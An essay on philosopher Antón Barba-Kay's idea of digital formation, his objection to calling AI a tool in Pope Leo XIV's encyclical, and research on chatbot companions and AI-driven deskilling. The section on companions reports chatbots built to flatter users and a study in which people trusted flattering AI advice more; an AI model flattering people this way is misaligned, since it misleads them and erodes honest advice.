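# Antón Barba-Kay on artificial intelligence, chatbots and the automation of human activity

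## What does Barba-Kay mean by digital formation?

The American philosopher Antón Barba-Kay uses the term "digital formation" for the way phones, computers and the internet shape their users' attention, desires and sense of what is real. "Formation" is an older word for the shaping of character over years, for example by a school or a religious order. Barba-Kay thinks that devices now have this effect on almost everyone, a few seconds at a time, and that hardly anyone notices. "Digital technology is no longer just a product, but our turn of mind," he writes, in a line quoted in a review in the magazine The Point. His views on artificial intelligence develop from this earlier argument about the internet.

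Barba-Kay received his doctorate from the University of Chicago's Committee on Social Thought in 2013 and taught philosophy at Catholic University until 2022. He then held the Robert B. Aird Chair of Humanities at Deep Springs College, a liberal arts college of fewer than thirty students on a cattle ranch in the Eastern Sierra. Georgetown Law's profile, *Antón Barba-Kay*, lists that chair as a former post, though reviewers usually place him at Deep Springs. He is now a Distinguished Fellow at the law school's Center on Privacy & Technology and a Senior Fellow at the Institute for Practical Ethics at UC San Diego.

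Barba-Kay sets out his account of digital formation in *A Web of Our Own Making: The Nature of Digital Formation* (Cambridge University Press, May 2023), his own summaries of its chapters, and a short blog post about it, *Antón Barba-Kay's "A Web of Our Own Making"* (2023). In the post, he compares writing the book to aiming at a moving target, since ChatGPT came out right after he sent off the final manuscript. He therefore wrote the book's passages on AI before most people had talked to a chatbot. He says he looked for principles that would hold in the long term, and he doubts anyone will be thinking about ChatGPT in twenty or thirty years. He returned to the subject in *There Is No Ethical Automation*, a 2024 article that the Institute for Practical Ethics lists, and in a 2026 essay on the papal encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*.

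### A difference in kind

Tools have always shaped the people who use them. The reviewer for Merion West, in *A Web of Our Own Making* (2024), gives the example of a child who is given a hammer and leaves dents all over the house. Barba-Kay accepts this but makes the stronger claim that the largest problems with digital technology are "intrinsic to the structure and logic" of the technology itself. If he is right, using a phone less, or buying it from a nicer company, would not solve the main problems.

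His argument begins in the book's introduction, *This Changes Everything (So What?)* (2023). Unlike a wheel or a steam engine, which does a particular physical job, a computer has no particular job and no preset limit on its uses. It is also a social technology, because it responds to its users and measures their responses in turn. A phone carries words to a friend, as a letter does, and also counts them, as a pedometer counts steps. Barba-Kay thinks this combination of measurement and communication is the most distinctive and transformative thing about the digital.

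The blog post reproduces a page of the book that gives a more everyday example. Grandparents start calling their grandchildren on Skype, at first in addition to visits. But the calls make distance easier to bear, so it becomes easier to move away from family, or to work from home and see less of the neighbours. After a while the calls replace some of the visits they were meant to supplement. Barba-Kay concludes that the internet is "a social lubricant, and therefore a social solvent". The example is a good one because nobody in it misuses the technology. But the telephone and cheap flights loosened family ties in much the same way, so the example doesn't show by itself that the internet differs from earlier technologies in kind rather than degree.

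His point about speed doesn't establish a difference in kind either. In the second chapter, *Led by Our Own Lights* (2023), Barba-Kay denies that technology is an independent force or that its progress is inevitable. Each new tool changes what people regard as possible and as necessary (walking to work means something different once everyone else drives). Technology only feels like an outside force because discoveries now arrive faster than norms and habits can settle around them. Societies had decades or centuries to absorb the printing press. *The Digital Apocalypse Is Here*, a review in The European Conservative, quotes his suggestion that more now separates a twelve-year-old from a fifty-year-old than separated ancient Egyptians born a thousand years apart. He may be right, but speed is a matter of degree, and a culture that has fallen behind can in principle catch up. Barba-Kay expects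 that it won't, because the pace keeps rising. His argument for a difference in kind rests instead on the idea of a natural technology.

### The six features of a natural technology

Barba-Kay calls a technology "natural" when it is so intuitive that its users do not notice how it changes them. Matthew Stripling divides the idea into six features in his review *A Web of Our Own Making*.

The first feature is immediacy. A toddler can work a tablet with no lessons. Barba-Kay contrasts this with reading in his first chapter, *Left to Our Own Devices* (2023), where he calls literacy "a hard-earned and laborious achievement". The second is the extension of the will. Someone who wants groceries presses a button, and they are on their way. This ease depends on a third feature, hidden material conditions. The shopper sees a smooth page but not the towers, fibre-optic cables and satellites behind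 it. Apple has made a selling point of this. The reviewer for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, quotes Apple's claim at the iPad 3 launch that technology is "at its very best when it's invisible".

But a light switch has all three features. A small child can use it, it acts at a touch, and the user doesn't see the power station behind it. The case for a difference in kind therefore has to rest on the other three features, or on how all six work together.

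Stripling's fourth feature is that people who use digital technology are also used by it. Someone browsing for shoes gives the shop a record of what she clicked, in what order, how often, and how long she stayed on each page, and the shop can use it to arrange what she sees next. She feels that she is in charge, but in Barba-Kay's words she is driving along routes "minutely and thoroughly planned for us to spend time and money on". A light switch doesn't do this, but neither does a word processor that sends nothing back to its maker, and that is digital too. Data collection on this scale looks like a decision by companies, which a law or a different business model could reverse, and this is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem is intrinsic. Barba-Kay could answer that whatever people do on a computer is already data, so the temptation to collect it is intrinsic to the technology.

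The fifth feature is that digital technology works directly on attention. Most tools alter the world, but digital technology mainly alters what its users are aware of. The European Conservative's reviewer describes lying in bed, deciding to watch one more YouTube video, and coming round two hours later. A novel can also absorb someone for an evening, but the reviewer replies that people feel guilty about the videos and not about the novel. This is weak evidence, since it may show only that people have learned to respect books. Barba-Kay draws a better distinction when he writes that digital technology "evokes the experience of total attention while tending to empty it of substance". Scrolling absorbs people without the years of practice a pianist needs to become lost in a concerto.

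Last, digital technology becomes the model of neutral thought. The Gospel Coalition's reviewer gives the example of an American football coach on fourth down, with two yards to go, who can kick the ball away or gamble on keeping it. According to the analytics, the gamble is the better choice. Most coaches don't fully understand the model behind that advice, but they can cite the numbers if the play fails. The numbers may well be right more often than the coach, but Barba-Kay's objection would stand even so. He worries that people defer to a model they made, with their own assumptions in it, as an authority above them, which he calls "a form of the primitive impulse to idolatry". AI belongs in this part of his scheme. According to The Point's reviewer, he fears that people will eventually redefine intelligence itself to fit the artificial version.

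That reviewer, who has taught at Deep Springs and knows Barba-Kay, also doubts that "natural" is the right word for any of this. The poet Horace wrote that you can drive nature out with a pitchfork but it will always come back, and the reviewer sees a small example in the public horror at an iPad Pro commercial, for which Apple apologised. Barba-Kay also uses the word ambiguously. Sometimes he means that a technology is effortless to use, and sometimes that it is erasing the line between human nature and human design. The toddler with the tablet is good evidence only for the first claim. The reviewer admits that the objection may not help much in practice, because a permanent human nature is little comfort to somebody who can't put the phone down.

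### Three ideals

What do people want from such a technology? Barba-Kay's fourth chapter, *Realities of Our Own Contrivance* (2023), names three ideals that he thinks underlie the uses of digital technology and go on to shape its users' goals:

- **Frictionlessness** is the wish to get what one wants without effort, delay or awkwardness.
- **Obedience** is the wish for a world, or a companion, that answers to our will. Chatbots are the obvious later case.
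- **Perfection** is the wish to remake oneself to a standard that machines can measure, free of chance, nature and history, or as Barba-Kay puts it, "no longer begotten but self-made".

All three are human wishes, hence the book's title. People are making the web that catches them, and Barba-Kay doesn't let them blame engineers for it. In *Clicks of Desire* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Tara Isabella Burton uses the search engine to explain obedience. Google's search engine, first called BackRub, now finishes a query before the user has finished the thought. On Barba-Kay's view, people often find the facts that suit a story they already want to tell, so they end up obeying themselves while feeling that they are consulting something objective. Burton finds Barba-Kay's alternative in his writing about love, by which he means attention to something outside the self that the self does not control.

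### The letter from Silicon Valley

The book's last chapter, *From My Inbox* (2023), is nine pages long. Barba-Kay's whole summary of it reads: "A fictional response to my book, by an imaginary skeptic." The sceptic is a Silicon Valley executive who emails him to ridicule the book and also offers him a job.

The executive uses part of the letter to insult critics of technology, saying that they type their complaints on a new iMac and are thrilled when a few strangers share them. The rest argues that people have never known what happiness is, but do know that they want bargains, amusement, some attention, and to be no worse off than most of their neighbours. The industry gives them these things, along with an image of perfection that makes suffering bearable by promising that technology will one day cure it. The executive asks what end could be higher than better health, less pain and more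 control over one's life. The European Conservative's reviewer hears an echo of Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor, the old cardinal who tells Christ that human beings would rather be comfortable than free. Dostoevsky's Christ answers with a kiss, but Barba-Kay ends the book without answering the executive.

The charge of hypocrisy does little damage to Barba-Kay's argument, because a man who can't give up his phone may still be right about phones. The claim about welfare is much harder to dismiss. He grants that digital technology has improved people's lives in particular ways and will continue to do so. In the blog post he says it changes so much that it is "almost impossible to judge whether our lives are radically improving or deteriorating". The executive could readily agree. Yet Barba-Kay also calls the digital revolution "a basically dehumanizing force", which is the sort of judgment he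 has said is almost impossible to make. By staying silent, he seems to admit that he can't win on the executive's terms, which are whether customers are satisfied.

Barba-Kay answers this objection earlier in the book. He argues that customers' satisfaction proves little if the product has shaped what satisfies them. The more intuitive people's digital choices seem, the stronger the sign that they can no longer see how those choices are changing their preferences. This is persuasive in the case of addiction. But as a general rule, it makes contentment evidence of harm, and presumably discontent is evidence of harm too, so it is hard to say what would count against his view.

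Reviewers read the book's ending differently. Daniel Witt, in Salvo's *Caught in a Web*, finds it pessimistic but apt, since it shows how hard the technology is to criticise. The Point's reviewer imagines Barba-Kay replying "No", like Bartleby, Melville's clerk who would prefer not to. That reply would at least fit the book's only advice: "If you've started, stop; if you haven't, don't". Those who can't stop should keep trying to think about what they are doing.

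### What the reviewers objected to

Most of these reviewers admired the book. Stripling calls it truly remarkable, and Burton thinks it may be the best single guide to the metaphysics of life online. Several wrote for Christian readers, who had their own reasons for being interested in idolatry and perfection. The European Conservative's reviewer calls Barba-Kay "a major prophet" but does not know whether he is religious.

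Witt complains that the prose is repetitive and the thesis perhaps "a bit too simplistic". He sums up the thesis as saying that digital technology is bad and nothing can be done about it. This is blunter than Barba-Kay's own position, since Barba-Kay denies that technological progress is inevitable. But Witt can cite Barba-Kay's blunt remedy, that "the only truly ethical use of digital technology is to disobey it". It is hard to distinguish a hearing aid from a video feed using a thesis about digital technology as such, and most practical questions about technology concern differences of that sort.

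Kelsey Lambright (2024), who reviewed the book for *Theological Librarianship*, a journal of the library association Atla, finds the argument hard to follow in places. She thinks a reader may need two or three attempts, and she would have liked more footnotes to clarify the terms. She seems to be right, since Barba-Kay uses "natural" in two senses. Lambright also considers the chapter on politics an outlier that might have made a separate book. In it, Barba-Kay argues that the internet destabilises political life by stripping speech of its context.

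Lambright's other, deeper criticism is that Barba-Kay writes as an American scholar of Western philosophy, and she expects his account to ring true mainly in affluent countries. He does discuss China, which he calls "the first fully developed digitocracy", but Lambright asks how non-Western philosophers would describe the same changes, or whether they would pose the question differently. She also wonders whether people without significant access to digital technology have any place in his argument. They should matter a good deal to it, because Barba-Kay says that the digital is changing what human beings want and what they count as real, and people who have lived without it are the closest thing to a comparison group.

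## Why does he deny that AI is a tool?

Barba-Kay applied his account of digital formation to AI in a 2026 essay on *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a long public letter setting out Catholic teaching. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on labour in the factory age. The Vatican published it on 25 May. Antonio Spadaro, a Vatican official, explains in Commonweal (2026) that Leo wants employers who automate to protect jobs and retrain workers, and wants laws that set age limits for digital devices. Barba-Kay objects to Leo's more basic idea of what kind of thing AI is.

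### Leo's sentence on neutrality

Leo says he rejects the neutrality thesis, the view that a technology is good or bad only according to how people use it. He does so early in the letter, where he compares the Tower of Babel with Nehemiah's rebuilding of the walls of Jerusalem, in which each family took a section. Proshant Chakraborty quotes the passage in *Pope Leo XIV's “Magnifica Humanitas” and Science and Technology Studies*. Leo writes that technology in the abstract is neither a solution to humanity's problems nor "inherently evil". In practice, he says, it is "never neutral", because it takes on the characteristics of the people who design it, pay for it, regulate it and use it.

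Barba-Kay thinks Leo has restated the view he means to reject. *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), an essay by L. M. Sacasas in his newsletter The Convivial Society, quotes the central passage of Barba-Kay's reply. Barba-Kay argues that people who call a technology neutral mean that it can do good or ill "and that it is up to us to decide well". He thinks Leo's sentence amounts to the same thing, so Leo ends up calling AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance", which Barba-Kay compares to calling cocaine "a valuable drug that should be snorted with a pinch of salt".

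Barba-Kay denies that AI is a tool because the word suggests "a set of circumscribed and targeted uses", whereas AI is "as multifarious as language". He also argues that digital technologies, like drugs, "transform the very conditions of our choosing and thinking". Advice to use AI well assumes that the user's judgement stays the same while she uses it, and he doubts that this is true of anyone.

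The word "tool" in the quotation about the valuable tool may be the translator's choice. The quotation closely matches a heading in the Italian text of Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), "Un aiuto prezioso che richiede attenzione", or "a valuable help that requires attention". "Help" is broader than "tool", since it could also describe a person or a medicine. But Leo does treat AI as something people can use well with enough care, so Barba-Kay's objection applies to either word.

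His claim that Leo has merely restated the neutrality thesis is weaker. Leo worries about algorithms that decide who gets credit, as Matthew Schultz notes in Mere Orthodoxy's *The Failures of Magnifica Humanitas*. If a bank uses one that its makers trained on years of unfair decisions, it will turn down the wrong people even if the clerk who runs it is conscientious. A defender of neutrality would hold the clerk responsible for using the system well, while Leo would hold responsible the people who designed it and paid for it, and these two views lead to different laws.

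Vincent Miller, a theologian who also wrote about the letter in Commonweal, says Leo makes the point about neutrality five times, and that use is only one of the letter's concerns. Elsewhere in the letter, Leo says the vision behind a technology, not its use, matters most. Miller thinks reading the letter as advice on using AI morally would be like reading *Pacem in terris*, the 1963 encyclical on peace, as advice on the proper use of nuclear weapons.

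Barba-Kay could make a better objection to Leo. If technology only takes on the character of the people around it, then good people would make good technology, and the technology itself would still be neutral. Leo would only have made its effects depend on the designer instead of the user. Barba-Kay thinks some effects follow from a technology no matter who makes it. On his account, Skype loosens family ties even though nobody designed it to.

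Schultz, a Protestant, gives an example of such an effect with AI. He imagines that the big AI companies do most of what Leo asks and even let users choose the moral tradition that their chatbot follows. In his story, John works ten or twelve hours a day in his father's struggling restaurant and talks to a therapy program about it. He has selected an agent called "Simply Human", but he could switch to "Ancient Light", which takes duties to parents more seriously. He eventually leaves the restaurant. Schultz argues that either choice would have taught John that honouring his father is one option on a menu. A public library also puts rival traditions side by side, but Schultz answers that books still pointed their readers towards living communities, while a chatbot can stand in for one. The story is invented, so it can't show that chatbots have this effect, but it illustrates the kind of effect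 that good designers might fail to prevent.

Pope Francis came closer than Leo to Barba-Kay's position. In *Laudato si'* (2015), he wrote that technological products are not neutral because "they create a framework which ends up conditioning lifestyles and shaping social possibilities". On this view, people and products act on each other. According to Catholic Moral Theology's *From the Archives*, this was a distinct change from the Church's earlier instrumentalism, the view of technology as a mere means. Leo's sentence looks like a small step back by comparison. But Francis also took designers and owners into account, adding that the framework follows the interests of "certain powerful groups".

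Barba-Kay's complaint about the disputed sentence is fair, but it does not fairly summarize Leo's letter, which as a whole seems to take a smaller step back. Spadaro reads Leo as arguing that AI is more than one tool among many because it creates a new social environment that can restructure consciousness, which is nearly Barba-Kay's view. Leo also writes that developers have "cultivated" modern AI systems more than they have built them, much as a farmer prepares the soil without making the fruit. If so, the systems may have characteristics that nobody chose. Chakraborty thinks even the disputed sentence comes close to the idea, common in the social study of technology, that social practices and technologies produce each other. His reading is generous, since the sentence covers only people's influence on technology.

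### Cocaine and language

A technology changes the conditions of choosing when using it affects the judgement needed to decide whether to keep using it. Similarly, someone deciding whether to have a third drink has to rely on judgement that the first two have already affected, and she may feel that she is thinking unusually clearly. A hammer doesn't affect judgement in this way. It may make a carpenter look for things to nail, but he can put it down and ask someone else whether the house needs more nails.

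Barba-Kay also compares AI to language. People can't step outside language to decide how much of it to use, because they need language to make the decision. Language has no fixed purpose, and it affects nearly everything a person thinks. AI resembles it at least in its range of uses, since the same chatbot can draft a will, explain a rash and write a best man's speech. The comparison fits large language models, the systems behind chatbots, much better than it fits AI in general. One of Sacasas's readers pointed out that a small program that does one job on a single computer is a tool in the ordinary sense.

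But the comparisons with language and cocaine support different conclusions. Language changes the conditions of choosing more than any drug does, and hardly anyone regrets having learned to speak. So the fact that AI changes how people choose and think isn't a sufficient objection to it. Another reader of Sacasas's essay suggested that the change may be the point, because it could let people think and make things that had seemed impossible. To justify comparing AI to cocaine, Barba-Kay has to show that it changes people for the worse. The comparison itself doesn't show this, but he tries to in what he writes about speech and skill.

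He also draws the line between tools and transforming technologies too sharply. A third reader mentioned the violin, a tool that changes a player's fingers, sense of rhythm and ear over many years, and so forms its user about as deeply as anything can. Barba-Kay accepts that all tools shape people, so he can't object to the violin on that ground. He would presumably say that the violinist works for the change and can hear it happening, while a natural technology changes people without their effort or knowledge. That seems right for cases such as scrolling, but it makes effort the important difference, and some uses of AI take much more effort than others. A student who asks a chatbot to find the holes in her proof, for example, is working quite hard.

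Cocaine is a valuable drug. Surgeons can use it as a local anaesthetic because the patient doesn't decide the dose. If AI were like cocaine, this would be a reason to distrust users who set their own limits and to want the outside controls that Leo asks for.

### Walking to work

Barba-Kay has another reason to doubt moderate use, besides the comparison with drugs, in a passage of *A Web of Our Own Making* that Salvo quotes at length. Before there were cars, people walked to work without deciding to. When cars arrive, driving is at first a marvel and soon becomes "what is done". Anyone who still wants to walk must now choose to every day, "with cussed stoicism". That resolve is hard to keep, because the car is there every morning, including rainy ones, and nobody will think less of him if he gives up.

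Barba-Kay concludes that once friction becomes optional "it is no longer a living option". He thinks people find it unbearable to make an effort they know is unnecessary. His walker may know exactly what he loses by driving and will probably still end up driving. This makes the argument more persuasive than the one about drugs, because it requires no claim about damaged judgement. It also applies easily to a solicitor who writes her own letters while everyone else in the office has a chatbot do it. Writing them used to be her job, but it has become a personal eccentricity that slows her down.

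Sacasas makes a similar point by citing Pascal, who thought the Stoics assumed that a person can always do what he can do once. Most people can use a chatbot carefully on a given afternoon, but to follow the advice to use AI wisely, they would have to do so every day, with products that Sacasas thinks are designed to wear down their vigilance.

The 2026 essay apparently gives a further reason to doubt that AI is a tool. Summarised Essays' *Should the Lion Lie Down With the Electric Lamb?*, a machine-made summary, reports that Barba-Kay contrasts industrial capitalism, which controlled people from the outside, with digital technologies, which work on them from within. On that account, a factory worker could at least tell that the demands on him came from someone else. The summary also reports that he thinks moderation comes too late because people are already losing skills.

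Still, plenty of people walk to work. Some live in cities that have made driving slow and parking expensive, and others walk with a friend who would be annoyed if they didn't turn up. Barba-Kay's wording allows for this, because he says it is hard to hold out "when it's just up to you", which describes people who resist alone. Groups can make holding out easier. Orthodox Jews who don't drive on the Sabbath, for example, don't reconsider the matter every Saturday.

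Leo seems to have something like this in mind. According to Spadaro, Leo wants education to teach people to "fast from artificial intelligence" to protect critical thinking. A fast differs from moderate use because it has a rule and set dates, and in a church other people fast too. Barba-Kay's argument is strong against telling each person to be sensible, but much weaker against a school that bans chatbots until a certain age, because the pupils don't have to choose the hard way every day.

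### If AI is an environment

Sacasas goes further than Barba-Kay's comparisons. AI, he writes, "is an environment, and you are in it". People can pick up a tool and put it down, but not their surroundings. He takes the contrast from the social critic Ivan Illich, who came to believe late in life that an age of systems had replaced the age of tools around the middle of the twentieth century. As Sacasas explains it, a person can stand over a tool but can't stand outside a system. He admits that, as far as he knows, Illich never worked out the distinction at length.

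Barba-Kay's denial that AI is a tool is easier to accept if a tool can become an environment. A car is a tool when somebody buys it. But once the shops have moved to the edge of town and the bus has stopped running, even people who have never owned a car live in a place built around cars. AI may already be an environment in an office where every program has an assistant and the boss expects a draft within the hour, but it is hardly one for a retired man who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe twice a month.

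Sacasas also claims that careful users change as much as careless ones. He cites a reader at a company of 600,000 people, who wrote to him that the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. A computer scientist told him something similar. Sacasas acknowledges that this evidence is anecdotal. The careful teams may also have been cautious before they used AI, and cautious people tend to like safe options.

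Barba-Kay takes a better argument from Charley Johnson, who criticises the writer Steven Johnson's advice to treat AI as a researcher, tutor and editor. Steven Johnson recommends asking chatbots for counterarguments because he knows they flatter. Charley Johnson replies that a user can hand her judgement over to the counterargument just as easily. She can reject every suggestion and still reach a conclusion she wouldn't have reached alone. But so can anyone who talks to a good human editor, and writers usually thank their editors for it. Charley Johnson has shown that careful users are open to influence, but he would also need to show that a chatbot's influence is worse than an editor's.

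Sacasas's remedy is "the training of our perception in an ascetical mode", which he prefers to media literacy. By asceticism he means roughly what Illich meant, a discipline through which people recover the use of their senses and, with it, the capacity for friendship. One long-time reader saw a problem with this remedy. If these technologies deform even the most vigilant people, it is unclear how training could help them. If training does help, by teaching people what to refuse and when, it looks very much like learning to use AI wisely, an idea Sacasas had just told his readers to drop.

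Training could still be useful, even if it doesn't make people immune to chatbots while they are using them. A drinker who can't rely on her judgement after two drinks can still decide at breakfast not to keep gin in the house. Similarly, someone who spends a month without chatbots gets some basis for comparison and can decide how to use them before she goes back. The reader is right, though, that this is a kind of wise use, and Sacasas could say so without weakening his argument much. He would also have to soften his claim about environments, because people can't take a break from air as they can from chatbots. He gives no example of anyone the training has helped, and Illich left the project unfinished.

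Another reader intends to go on calling AI a tool because the word counters a myth. He feels under pressure to think of AI as a friend or a conscious mind, and "tool" implies neither. Barba-Kay ought to have some sympathy with this, given his worry about companions that answer to our will. The word is useful for denying that a chatbot is somebody. It becomes misleading when people take it to mean that using a chatbot won't change them, but this reader, the same one who had the violin in mind, doesn't take it that way.

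Barba-Kay claims less for resistance than Sacasas does. Salvo quotes his warning that walking away from digital technology "will not be a permanent solution or a widespread one". He thinks there have only ever been temporary reprieves, which a few unlikely people won for one more generation. He tells his readers to "hold out, stay a while longer". Leo ends his letter in much the same spirit, with a line from Tolkien about doing what one can for the years one lives in.

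## What does he think people lose when chatbots talk, write and think for them?

Barba-Kay's ideal of obedience, the wish for a companion that answers to our will, suggests that chatbot users lose other people's company. In a passage of *A Web of Our Own Making* that Salvo quotes, he describes a digital "someone" who seems to know the user better than she knows herself, "but whose sole business is to be at your flattering disposal". Applying this 2023 passage to later chatbots extends his argument only a little, since a chatbot that never tires of its user's problems fits the description better than a search engine does.

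Barba-Kay thinks a chatbot companion can't give what another person gives, because people discover themselves to be "real and at stake" only in dealing with something that exceeds them. A friend may be busy or bored by a story, or may think the person telling it was in the wrong. Her company is worth having partly because she could be somewhere else. Barba-Kay writes of reaching for his phone that "each time, it's only ever me again." Similarly, a companion whose responses are fitted to the user's preferences leaves the user alone with them.

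Brian Boyd retells a New York Times story about Celeste, a twice-divorced 66-year-old whose boyfriend, Max, is a ChatGPT bot. Boyd's essay, *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), is the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Celeste likes not having to pick up Max's socks and turns him off when she doesn't want to deal with him. When her son told her that love grows through disagreement and compromise, she agreed and said this was why children shouldn't have chatbots, but she thought Max was perfect for lonely people her age.

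Barba-Kay's argument explains what Max can't give Celeste, but it doesn't show that she would be better off with nobody, which is the alternative she has in mind. To show that, he needs the point from his Skype example, that a supplement to company slowly becomes a substitute for it. This could easily happen to Celeste, because another bad first date looks even less worth the trouble when Max is at home. But we can't tell from her story whether she would otherwise have met anyone.

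Developers could also build less obedient companions. Boyd mentions Noora, a Stanford chatbot that helps people with autism practise responding to others. But he also cites a study in which people seeking advice about their social lives preferred flattering AI answers to both human advice and blunter AI answers, and trusted them more. Companies may therefore struggle to sell blunt companions. And users who choose a blunt setting are still deciding how the companion treats them, much like people who pay a trainer to shout at them, though a trainer can drop a client.

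Users don't fully control the companion, either. Boyd describes a man who had customised ChatGPT to flirt with him and who cried when he learned that its memory would reset after 100,000 words. He couldn't keep the companion he had customised, because it belonged to a company. This fits Barba-Kay's view that people who use digital technology are also used by it, and it makes "obedience" a slightly misleading word for what they get.

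### Words without a speaker

Barba-Kay also says that people must either explain what makes reading, writing and speech distinctly human or be open to "redefining what logos is at all". A reader quotes him on this in the comments on Sacasas's essay at The Convivial Society. *Logos* is a Greek word that means both speech and reason, and philosophers have long used it to mark what is distinctive of human beings. Now that a program can produce a clear argument on request, anyone who thought that producing arguments made humans distinctive has to find something else that does or give up the claim.

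They could point out that speakers answer for what they say. If a man says "I'll be there at six" and hasn't come by seven, the woman waiting can be angry with him. If a chatbot says it, she has nobody to be angry with, except perhaps the company. Boyd instead imagines a churchgoer who hears a learned but oddly flat sermon, then finds out that the pastor had a busy week and got it from an AI. Boyd worries less about the quality of the sermon than about the pastor, because preparing a talk "shapes the speaker as much as the audience".

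Both answers concern what people do with words, so neither depends on chatbots writing badly. This makes them easier to defend than another claim that The Point's reviewer finds in the book, that AI can't judge or deliberate and so can't tell anyone whom to marry. Chatbots already give opinions on that, and the opinions may be sensible. Barba-Kay would do better to say that the person who marries on a chatbot's advice has to live with the decision.

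His demand is also too strict. Plenty of people love singing without being able to say what makes it distinctly human, and they don't need to redefine music when a machine produces a good song. They do have to care whether somebody is singing, and he reportedly thinks people are ceasing to care. According to the machine-made summary at Summarised Essays, he says Pope Leo's encyclical condemns transhumanism, the project of using technology to transcend human limits, but misses a "de facto" version of it, in which people give up the distinction between human and artificial without any such project, because they no longer mind which one they are dealing with.

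Boyd's essay contains evidence on both sides. In one study, evaluators judged 45% of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions empathetic, compared with 4.6% of physicians' answers. A college student who had used ChatGPT for an assignment told her professor that nobody had ever given her thinking such pure attention. On the other hand, when a company advertised an AI companion necklace throughout the New York subway, riders wrote "AI is not your friend" on the posters. Boyd also mentions preliminary findings that AI companions raise users' self-esteem, especially among users who think the chatbot is conscious. Those users seem to want somebody to be there and to believe that somebody is.

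People may simply care who wrote some things and not others. Hardly anyone minds who wrote a parking notice, and a patient with a rash may want only a correct answer in a kind tone. A widow would probably mind very much if she learned that a chatbot had written the condolence letters she received. If Barba-Kay is right, fewer people should come to mind in cases like hers, but these examples don't show whether attitudes change over time.

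### What happens to skill

Barba-Kay reportedly argues against moderate use partly because deskilling is already pervasive. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. The same summary gives the examples of finding the way without GPS and remembering phone numbers, though these may be the summariser's own. Researchers have begun to measure the effect on more important skills.

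A Polish study suggests that doctors who start using software to find growths in the bowel may become worse at finding them without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study, in which Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced the software for colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. The review found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

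A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after they gave it up. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of examinations at first, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between the first and last figures. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed. Six of the 13 doctors got worse between the first phase and the last, five got better and two stayed the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

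Pedersen and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegians had stopped. An earlier study found that doctors' eyes move less across the screen when the software is on, and the habit could carry over to the next patient. The loss may therefore be temporary for doctors who give up AI, but Barba-Kay doesn't expect many people to give it up. Most people's use of chatbots is also closer to that of the Polish doctors, who had the software on for one patient and off for the next.

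AI can also improve learning. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The evidence is weak, because the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Still, the result makes sense, since a trainee learns what to look for when the software marks a growth she missed.

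Programming is somewhat closer to writing and thinking than spotting polyps is. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library, a package of ready-made code, that none of them had used before. They gave a random half a chatbot that could write all the code, then quizzed everyone without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research, the chatbot group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. The chatbot group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people working without the chatbot had made and fixed more errors.

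The random assignment makes this good evidence that the chatbot caused the difference. But the researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, which must have tempted people to let the chatbot do the work. And because the session took about an hour, the experiment can't show whether the gap would last or grow.

How people used the chatbot also seems to have mattered a lot. Twelve participants relied on it to write or fix their code. Shen and Tamkin sorted them into three groups, each of which averaged below 40%. Another twelve asked it to explain things, and their groups averaged 65% or more, about the same as people with no chatbot. Seven of those twelve asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. But the participants chose their own approach, so the curious ones might have done well anyway.

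Barba-Kay might find the experiment's failed pilots more interesting than its results. In the first pilot, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about 25% still did. They faced a choice like that of his walker, who must decide every morning not to drive. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found a similar pattern. Participants asked for AI help more often when they had to give up less to get it, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

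The best-known study of writing provides much weaker evidence. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues had 54 people write essays over several months with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, had trouble quoting what they had just written, and felt the least ownership of their essays. In a last session, 18 participants switched conditions, and the former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connections when they wrote without tools. On the project's website, the researchers call the study preliminary and note that all the participants came from a few neighbouring universities.

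In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that it needed about 159 participants. They say weaker connectivity needn't mean less thinking. They also note that people with a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools, which is odd if relying on a tool is itself the problem. They suggest that the ChatGPT users may have felt less like authors because they had written less. That seems right, and it counts a little against Barba-Kay's fear of indifference, since these people could still tell their own words from the chatbot's.

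In larger studies, researchers have to infer AI use from indirect signs. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among users with no link to two elite competitions, those who showed stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. But among newer users who reached one of those competitions, the ones who had shifted most towards AI tended to do better without it. The paper's explanation is that the competition selects people who use AI to help them practise over those who let it do the practice for them. The data fit this explanation but can't prove that AI caused either result.

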